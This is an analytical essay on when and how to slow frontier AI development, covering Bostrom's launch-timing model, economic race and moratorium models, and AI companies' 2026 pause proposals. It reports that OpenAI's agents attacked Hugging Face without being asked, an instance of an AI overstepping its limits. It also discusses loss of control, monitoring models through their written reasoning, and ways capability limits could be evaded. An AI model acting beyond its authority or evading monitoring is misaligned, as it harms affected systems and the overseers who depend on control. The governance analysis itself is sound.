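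The critic has the stronger argument. People can care much more about their families than about distant descendants and still want humanity to continue, and even a little concern for the future changes the best launch date. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. In the example of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the reader's method lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

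Häggström's other objection is that the paper never mentions consent. He would not require everyone on Earth to agree to a launch, since that would amount to a ban, but he wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people would find the question absurd if they were offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He rejects the paternalism of overriding them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

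When another commenter complained that the surgery comparison ignores what the patient wants, Bostrom replied that the patient normally makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the options can help. He said he was examining the consequences of different choices, regardless of who ought to make them. He also expected that the actual decision process wouldn't be "morally optimal or maximally legitimate".

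That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result. A surgeon who has shown that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs permission to perform it. The best date also differs between a healthy young person and a dying old one, so no launcher could choose a date that suits everybody. A vote would at least show how many people accept the gamble, and delay would allow time to hold one.

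A reader raised a different objection to the 97% figure. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. Under the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then exactly as acceptable as the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would consider the second option monstrous, but the first is worse for someone who cares at all about future generations, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children.

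Bostrom answered that he never called a 97% risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would increase average life expectancy, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also thought there could be a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing technology to progress. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

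The moral distinction matters somewhat for a government deciding whether to forbid research, but much less for the launcher, who isn't merely allowing something to happen. As the reader replied, the more elaborate models also permit launching at very high risk. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the best launch date under Bostrom's timing formula is nearly nine years away, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

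The model does reach a launch date, although the same reader suspected that it never could. The reader's concern was that a three-year wait might be best today and again next year, because the calculation always covers whoever is then alive. But in the model, research has lowered the risk by next year, so the remaining wait is shorter, and the launch comes when the risk reaches the fixed threshold. Real decision-makers could still keep postponing it, for the reasons Bostrom gives in his discussion of an international ban.

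Häggström's main worry is that the paper will encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who he thinks already has strong motives to press ahead. Bostrom wrote that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and his own advice includes slowing down at the end as well as moving quickly before then. But a developer can move quickly without anyone's help, whereas it may need its rivals to cooperate if it is to pause before the launch.

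## Economic models of delay, with and without a rival

Bostrom's formula gives the best launch date for people who are free to choose one. Economists have built similar models, in which a single planner decides how much danger to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Other models add a rival who may launch while the planner waits, and in these models some policies that look safe for a lone planner become dangerous.

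### One planner and no rival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version published in an economics journal in 2024), Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of extinction. He assumed that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by *g* = 10% and has a *δ* = 1% chance of killing everyone. He made up the 1% and chose a generous figure for growth.

Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, typical figures are $250,000 and $40,000, so *v* is about 6. A 1% chance of death then costs people about 6% of a year's consumption, and they gain 10%, so the AI is worth using. But *v* rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The planner should stop when

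*v* = *g*/*δ*

which is 10 in this example.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number *γ*, which applies here to consumption, not to length of life as in Bostrom's paper. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If *γ* is 2, welfare rises much more slowly and can never exceed a fixed limit.

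| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Accepted chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is only 5. Since *v* is already 6, the planner should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases.

If *γ* is 2, even a singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would not justify a large risk of extinction. With Jones's figures, welfare is 6 units today and can never exceed 7, so people should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction to reach that limit.

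Longer lives change the answer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. If AI doubled the time people had left, someone who valued every year equally would accept a risk of up to 50%, even without becoming richer. Jones therefore found, as Bostrom did, that large risks can be acceptable if AI greatly reduces mortality.

People would also disagree about the gamble because some are richer than others. When *γ* is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of about 11% by Jones's formula, while someone with twice the average should accept none. The people who control AI companies and governments are mostly rich, so by the model they should be more cautious than the public, though in practice they might also expect a much larger share of the gains.

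It is doubtful that so much should depend on *γ*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of function, warns that such functions use a number describing how individuals spread their consumption over time to represent humanity's willingness to risk extinction. For example, someone could be relaxed about saving for retirement and still refuse to risk everyone's life.

Jones asked how much to use AI, not how long to wait. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, extended his model to pauses. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error in those results and said that, with the error corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

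Waiting also carries risk if dangerous technology already exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can lower total risk because it brings protective technology sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety. Speed reduces state risk by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous stage. But in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they add that speed increases transition risk if the danger from experiments rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation.

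As an illustration, suppose that a stretch of progress at today's speed carries a 1% state risk and a 4% transition risk, and that the yearly danger from experiments rises with the square of the speed. At *x* times today's speed, the total risk in percentage points is roughly

1/*x* + 4*x*

which is lowest at half speed, where it is 4% instead of 5%. At a tenth of today's speed it would be over 10%. As long as there is any state risk, the safest speed in a model like this is above zero, though it may be well below the current one.

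A government also has to control companies that care less than it does about harm to the public. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator that doesn't know how fast a company is learning about its own technology. Some dangers show up only when the company builds something bigger, and others only with time. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the limit as it learns more.

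The limit works because the company is biased towards going too fast. If it chooses to go slower than the rules allow, it has probably learned something worrying, and the public benefits from its caution too. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later, so it doesn't need to commit to it in advance. But the proof assumes that the regulator can stop everyone who might build the technology, and a speed limit on American companies would not slow a Chinese one.

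### Why more competitors and better information can make a race worse

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) credits Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman with the first formal model of an AI race. In the model, each team chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of catastrophe.

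More teams can make this worse by shrinking the leader's head start. Suppose the teams' positions are spread at random over twelve months of progress. With two teams, the leader is on average four months ahead of its nearest rival. With five teams the average gap is two months, and with eleven it is one month. A leader that wants to stay ahead can spend only the length of the gap on safety, so it can take fewer precautions as more teams join.

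Knowing how their rivals are doing can also make teams less careful. If two teams know that they are level, and one plans three months of testing, the other can win by testing for slightly less. The first then has a reason to cut its own testing, and so on until neither does any. If they don't know each other's position, skipping a week of tests helps a team only if its rival is within a week of it, but always makes its own system more dangerous. Each team therefore has less reason to skip tests. Knowing can sometimes help, though, since a team that learns it is two years ahead doesn't need to rush.

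This is a problem for plans that rely on openness, such as Plan A, because competitors would learn from companies' disclosures how close they are. Sharing this information is fairly safe while both governments enforce a shared ceiling, but it could make the race more dangerous if the ceiling failed.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise concludes that the danger depends on market structure, companies' resources, and institutions as well as on the technology.

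### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Aschenbrenner and others argue that a country should keep racing whatever its rival does, because stopping would give the rival the lead. Roussel and colleagues tested this claim with a game between two countries, each of which chooses to race or to pause. Racing gives a country a better chance of finishing first, but if it finishes first, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A country that pauses may still finish first, though more slowly, and the model assumes its system is then perfectly safe.

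A safe win is worth 1 point. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. A loss of control costs both countries *C* points. Suppose the two are evenly matched and both pause. Each has a 50% chance of winning safely, worth 0.5 points. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a country that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time. Its expected result is

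0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. A mutual pause is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But if one country expects the other to race, it does better to race as well unless *C* is above 8.9. The table applies the paper's formulas to evenly matched countries in three cases.

| Case | Always race | Pause if the rival does | Always pause |
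|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Same, with twice the uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the middle column, countries need to trust each other, and inspections might help. A moratorium is easier to sustain if people are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, because a sprint is then less likely to win. It is also easier to sustain if losing is less harmful, which is a reason to offer the loser a share of the benefits, provided the offer is believable before the race is over.

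The outcome is different when one country is well ahead. If the leader would win 90% of the time at equal effort, it should pause whatever its rival does once *C* reaches about 1, but the rival should race against a paused leader until *C* exceeds 3.7. Between those values, only the leader pauses. Its chance of finishing first then falls from 90% to 67%, which makes a launch by the rival more than three times as likely.

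Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This is evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show whether any government thinks a loss of control would be bad enough, compared with losing to a rival, to justify a pause. Setting up a safety institute is also a much smaller sacrifice for a country than giving up a race.

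The paper's assumption most favorable to pausing is that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe. If a pause reduced the risk from 15% to only 10%, letting the rival catch up would be much harder to justify.

### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

How much safety a pause buys is the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan. Gan's paper studies four options that the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 for pacing American companies:

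1. A temporary pause in improving frontier models, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. In the project's example these are 70% and 25%, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable.
3. A rule that companies' AI research must use older models, for example nine months behind the newest.
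4. A limit on the risk of existential catastrophe, such as 1% per company per month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

The limit on risk can conflict with the need to stay ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would take about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows 12 months of delay at every stage of development. A policy must both keep the monthly risk below the limit and meet this 12-month deadline.

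The model covers the transition from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that people lose control. Three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when progress is fastest and the AIs are most capable.

The risk ceiling in the example is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% altogether. Without safety research, merely operating the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months if companies put all their computing power into safety, or about 17 months in all. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the work will take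 more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Thirty months of pure safety research would also leave no computing power for building the final model. Gan's solution is for companies to first spend a year using all their computing power for safety research, making no capability progress. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then follow the original development schedule with an eighth of it instead of half. The other seven-eighths still goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

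Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. A regulator able to rule out lower productivity could choose a version with smaller losses for customers.

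| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for, relative to Gan's estimate | Can it promise both limits? | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | No | – |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown | – |
| 69% | Yes | 13% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% |

The 75% and the 18 months are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. So is its estimate that the risk would fall to about 40% if assessors had to approve each company's safety case. Gan treats that arrangement as a 12-month pause and infers from the drop in risk that each month of safety research removes about 8% of all later danger. Nobody has tested whether a month of research has an effect like that. Surveys of AI researchers, which also collect judgments, give median risks of 5% to 10%, much lower than 75%.

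Whether slowing down helps at all can depend on how productive safety research is. If safety research achieves nothing, the minimum shares for customers and safety increase the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because companies spend longer operating dangerous models. Making researchers use older models increases it by 17 points, because most of that delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

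The best time to pause also depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If half the knowledge is lost along the way, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time for a year's pause is about nine months into the period instead of at the start. That is closer to Bostrom's advice to pause late. But a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

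A monthly ceiling on danger is also weaker than it sounds. A 4.9% danger every month for 30 months amounts to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's policy does much better only because it keeps the danger far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Companies can also find computing power for safety research without delaying anything. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models taking it from customers and leaving capability research alone. If customers give up the equivalent of about two months of services, a starting risk of 75% falls to 51%, and one of 25% falls to 14%. For the same loss of services, slowing capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. A company could divert computing power from its customers on its own without losing any of its lead, though it would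 lose revenue. The benefit again depends on how productive safety research is assumed to be.

### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* allows a year for delay, which is longer than the leader's four-to-eight-month lead. The lead lasts longer because a follower that studies the leader's models and copies its methods slows down as it gets closer and has less to copy. For a six-month lead to last a year, the follower must get about 81% of its initial progress from the leader. If it kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months. The leader's room to pause therefore depends on the follower being mostly an imitator, which nobody has measured. Security matters for the same reason, since halving the flow of ideas to the follower would extend the year to about 15 months.

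When the follower is racing, a rule that reduces the risk from one country's AI can increase the risk to the world. In Gan's example, a monthly ceiling reduces the danger from the leader's AI from 75% to 65% if we ignore the follower. With the follower included, the ceiling increases the total risk from 80% to 97%. It slows the leader near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones after doing less safety research.

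Other forms of delay do better. If the leader pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power to safety, the total risk is 29%, assuming that whoever finishes first ends the danger from the other country, perhaps by stopping its project. If both countries continue to the end, the risk is 94% with the leader's pause and 99% without it. If the follower's safety research were as good as the leader's, the risk with the pause would fall from 94% to 62%, so sharing safety research with a rival can protect the country that shares it.

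An agreement that stops both countries avoids many of these problems but gets harder to enforce over time. Both countries keep their existing models, so the visible gap between them stays the same. But their computing power doubles every six months, so the longer the agreement lasts, the faster a country could progress by cheating.

| When the follower starts cheating | Time to catch the paused leader |
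|---|---|
| At the start | 12 months |
| After 1 year | 8.6 months |
| After 2 years | 5.7 months |

After two years, inspectors therefore have less than half as much time to find a secret project as they had at the beginning. An inspection system that usually takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at first but too slow by the end of the first year.

Gan also works out when the inspections stop being worth their cost. In an invented example, each country gets 2.5 points from the agreement, 1 point from an open race, and 3.2 points if it cheats without getting caught in time. If inspectors catch it, the race resumes and it gets 1 point. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance *d* of getting caught in time satisfies

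3.2(1 − *d*) + *d* = 2.5

so *d* is about 32%. Inspectors must reach that percentage within a shrinking period, which costs more and more. After 18.9 months, the inspections cost as much as the whole benefit of the agreement, and the countries would rather race. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement lasts until about month 32. If they cost twice as much, it never starts.

In this example, cheating would succeed 68% of the time even when the rival doesn't gain from it on average. A government that considers the rival's success intolerable would want that chance to be far lower, and would need to pay for much more inspection.

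Rivals of similar strength have less time before the follower catches up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for the agreement to work at the baseline cost. But an agreement that also requires both countries to do equally good safety research could last about 25 months, because cooperation becomes safer and cheating less attractive.

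The five-year pause in Plan A is much longer than any of these periods. But the clock runs down only because computing power keeps growing, so limiting chip production could slow or stop the clock. This is another argument for the version of Plan A that restricts the number of chips as well as their use.

Fear of catastrophe can also make the agreement less stable. If a race is 80% likely to kill everyone, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused and let the cheater win. The cheater then has no reason to fear getting caught. When Gan puts the model's own catastrophe risks into the game, the threat to resume the race becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. People who expect almost any launch to end in extinction would therefore need another way to punish cheating, such as the sabotage Hendrycks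 and colleagues describe.

### Adding a worse launcher

Most of these models don't include a launcher who would do lasting harm with a working system. Jones, Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out rivals entirely. In Gan's two papers on a single company, the rival only sets a deadline, so a democratic ally a month ahead would break the promise in the same way as a dictatorship with the same lead.

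In the game by Roussel and colleagues, the loser gets at least 0 points, so a rival's safe victory is at worst a lost prize. It's possible to include a worse rival by changing the scale. Count extinction as a loss of 100% of the future's value and a safe win for one's own country as a loss of zero. If a safe win for the rival destroys a share *m* of that value, then

*C* = (1 − *m*)/*m*

For evenly matched countries and the lower level of uncertainty, the threshold of 1.6 means each would keep to a mutual pause only if it expected the other's victory to destroy less than about 39% of the value. The threshold of 8.9 means a country would pause alone only if it expected that loss to be under 10%. Someone who puts *m* at 74%, as in the opening example, should race even if the rival has stopped.

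This result depends on the 15% risk. If a racing country had a 75% chance of losing control, it would have only a 25% chance of winning safely even if it were sure to finish first, compared with 50% if both countries paused. Each should then keep to the pause, even if it considered the other's victory as bad as extinction.

*Agreements Have a Clock* comes closest to including a worse launcher, because the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. But in its inspection game, a country whose rival wins still keeps the value its citizens get from surviving, which can't be negative and in the baseline is a fifth of the value of winning. The game can therefore represent a very bad defeat, but not a regime under which people would be better off dead.

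All of these games also treat each country as a single player, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments contain people with their own ambitions. A president who hopes to use superintelligence to stay in office might race when the country would be better off pausing, and the other country's inspectors could not detect that motive.

A rough calculation combines Gan's learn-first policy with the risk of a worse launcher. Suppose the careful company's risk falls from 75% to 8% if it waits, and that a power-seeking rival has a 75% risk and would destroy 74% of the value if it kept control. The expected loss from a launch by the rival is then about 94%. Waiting is still better unless it gives the rival more than a 78% chance of launching first.

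Now suppose the risk at full speed is 10%, the top of the range in the surveys. If safety research reduces the danger in the same proportion, the careful company's risk falls to about 0.6%, while a launch by the rival has an expected loss of about 77%. Waiting is then worse if it gives the rival more than a 12% chance of launching first. None of the papers estimates how likely such a launch is.

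## The AI companies' own slowdown in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have long justified building frontier AI by arguing that if someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, careful developers should lead. OpenAI's founders wrote in 2015 that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with a similar aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

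Amodei (2026) also believes that a careful company can make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates name a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic.

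Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. So the more companies accept the careful-developer argument, the faster the field moves. Once Anthropic existed, two companies each had a reason to stay ahead of the other. An extra competitor also leaves the leader less time for safety, as in the economists' models of AI races.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This follows from the careful-developer argument, since a company that is barely ahead loses its lead if it stops. But if every company adopts the same condition and none has a significant lead, none will pause, however dangerous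 the models become.

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on arms control. It said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

### Why the companies changed their position

In July, employees of the frontier companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their statement with 1,386 signatories, warns that automated research could speed up development until people can no longer understand or control the results. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they asked for government support because each company and country is under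 pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

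On 12 September, Amodei went further and called for slower development. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though more code doesn't necessarily mean better models.

His second reason was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He acknowledged that Anthropic's models had caused similar but less severe incidents, and he wanted every company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

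Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, so he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His argument answers one of the main objections to the 2023 letter, but it doesn't show how much risk a year of research would remove.

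Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption.

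Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call within hours. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), but he said the companies would need the government's help with international coordination. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

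Before these endorsements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had privately discussed an industry body to set safety standards, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, which draws on the Washington Post. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also halted a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. Both decisions applied only to OpenAI's own work.

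On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to embedded evaluators. An auditor could help verify a slowdown, but the companies would first have to agree to slow down.

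### The proposals of 30 November

In the second part of his essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law covering frontier companies:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The authorities could block release, training or internal use.
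3. Every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept resident supervisors.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. The wait would be about 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds, and could stop a company from training or using a model beyond a threshold without adequate safeguards.

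Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power, but he proposes no figures, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out. He suggests that an agency such as CAISSI, a federal body for AI safety, could set them. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied with the federal law could still be liable for harm.

Anthropic has also taken some steps without waiting for a law. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January.

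During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow. The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

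As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published a statement by Altman and Brockman, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew.

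This could mean a much longer delay than Amodei's waiting period. Altman and Brockman think that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so some limit would remain after researchers solved the alignment problem. They also reject a gradual handover of control to AI, which is how Plan A ends. But they did not say where the first limit should be. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

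At the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people could monitor its model. Researchers now often do this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it solves a problem. Brockman warns that this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. OpenAI has decided to publish its own scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

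*A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction is no better. Scoring every model per character on the same secret text would solve that problem. But further training can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without improving its prediction of text, so a limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests.

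The table compares the measures.

| Measure | What it delays | For how long | Who decides | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Little, except through embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Anthropic | Little, except through embedded evaluators |
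| Amodei's proposed wait | Using a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Congress, then an agency | Company records, through evaluators |
| Amodei's proposed thresholds | Training or using a model without adequate safeguards | Until the safeguards are adequate | An agency | Test results and audits |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Progress beyond each threshold | Until the company demonstrates safeguards | Not specified | Published perplexity scores |

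Altman and Brockman's statement calls for shared standards but mentions no inspectors or penalties. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more specific about enforcement. It suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how much capability grows each year, and that an international authority could inspect the largest projects.

### How much time the waits would gain

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because a company can keep using its older models for research. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, then in a wait of *T* days the older models do work that would have taken *T*/*s* days with the new one. The wait therefore costs

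*T*(1 − 1/*s*)

days of progress.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule delays progress only a little while AI gives researchers modest help, but by almost the full length of the wait once AI does most of the research. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A fixed wait would keep the steps of progress from getting ever shorter, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation. If only the newest model can build its successor, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26.

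In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will go through six more generations after recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Amodei's legislative proposal is therefore much more serious than Anthropic's experiment, if a law can define a new generation.

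That may be difficult, because a company could make many small improvements, none of which would count as a significantly more capable model. The exemption for safety research could be another loophole. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, also makes it more useful for building the next one.

The delay to pretraining may also set progress back by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued. If Anthropic's computing power grows fourfold a year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks and can make up some of the lost time.

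### What outsiders can verify

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to start. Some people suspect that Anthropic missed a deadline and called it caution. The same post points out, however, that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did move the date, though this is weaker evidence than a record that an outsider has inspected.

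Embedded evaluators could provide such a record. METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could see when a training run began, or whether researchers had used a new model during its 14-day wait. Amodei gave a good reason for having evaluators when he admitted that Anthropic chooses what its safety reports include and omit. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, cites this remark as evidence that a long report isn't necessarily complete.

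Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for accepting evaluators but says neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California law and another that it actually follows.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan blog, claims that the available auditors all have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. It does not show that those ties have changed any auditor's findings, but it is reasonable to demand independence. A law could require that auditors disclose their funding and that the government, rather than the company, choose them.

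### Who would gain from the rules

The most common charge against Anthropic is regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes its industry's rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has made this accusation since 2025. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply only or disproportionately to frontier companies.

Critics can point to a bill that Anthropic has promoted in Congress. A post quoted by Hot Air says the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, although the leading models now use about 10²⁷. The laws in California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. The draft's lower threshold would cover models the size of GPT-4 and might burden a start-up that adapts an existing open-weight model. This objection is strong, but raising the threshold to 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ would address most of it.

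Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects instead that the leaked draft would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than no bill. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, and Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should usually be free to go further.

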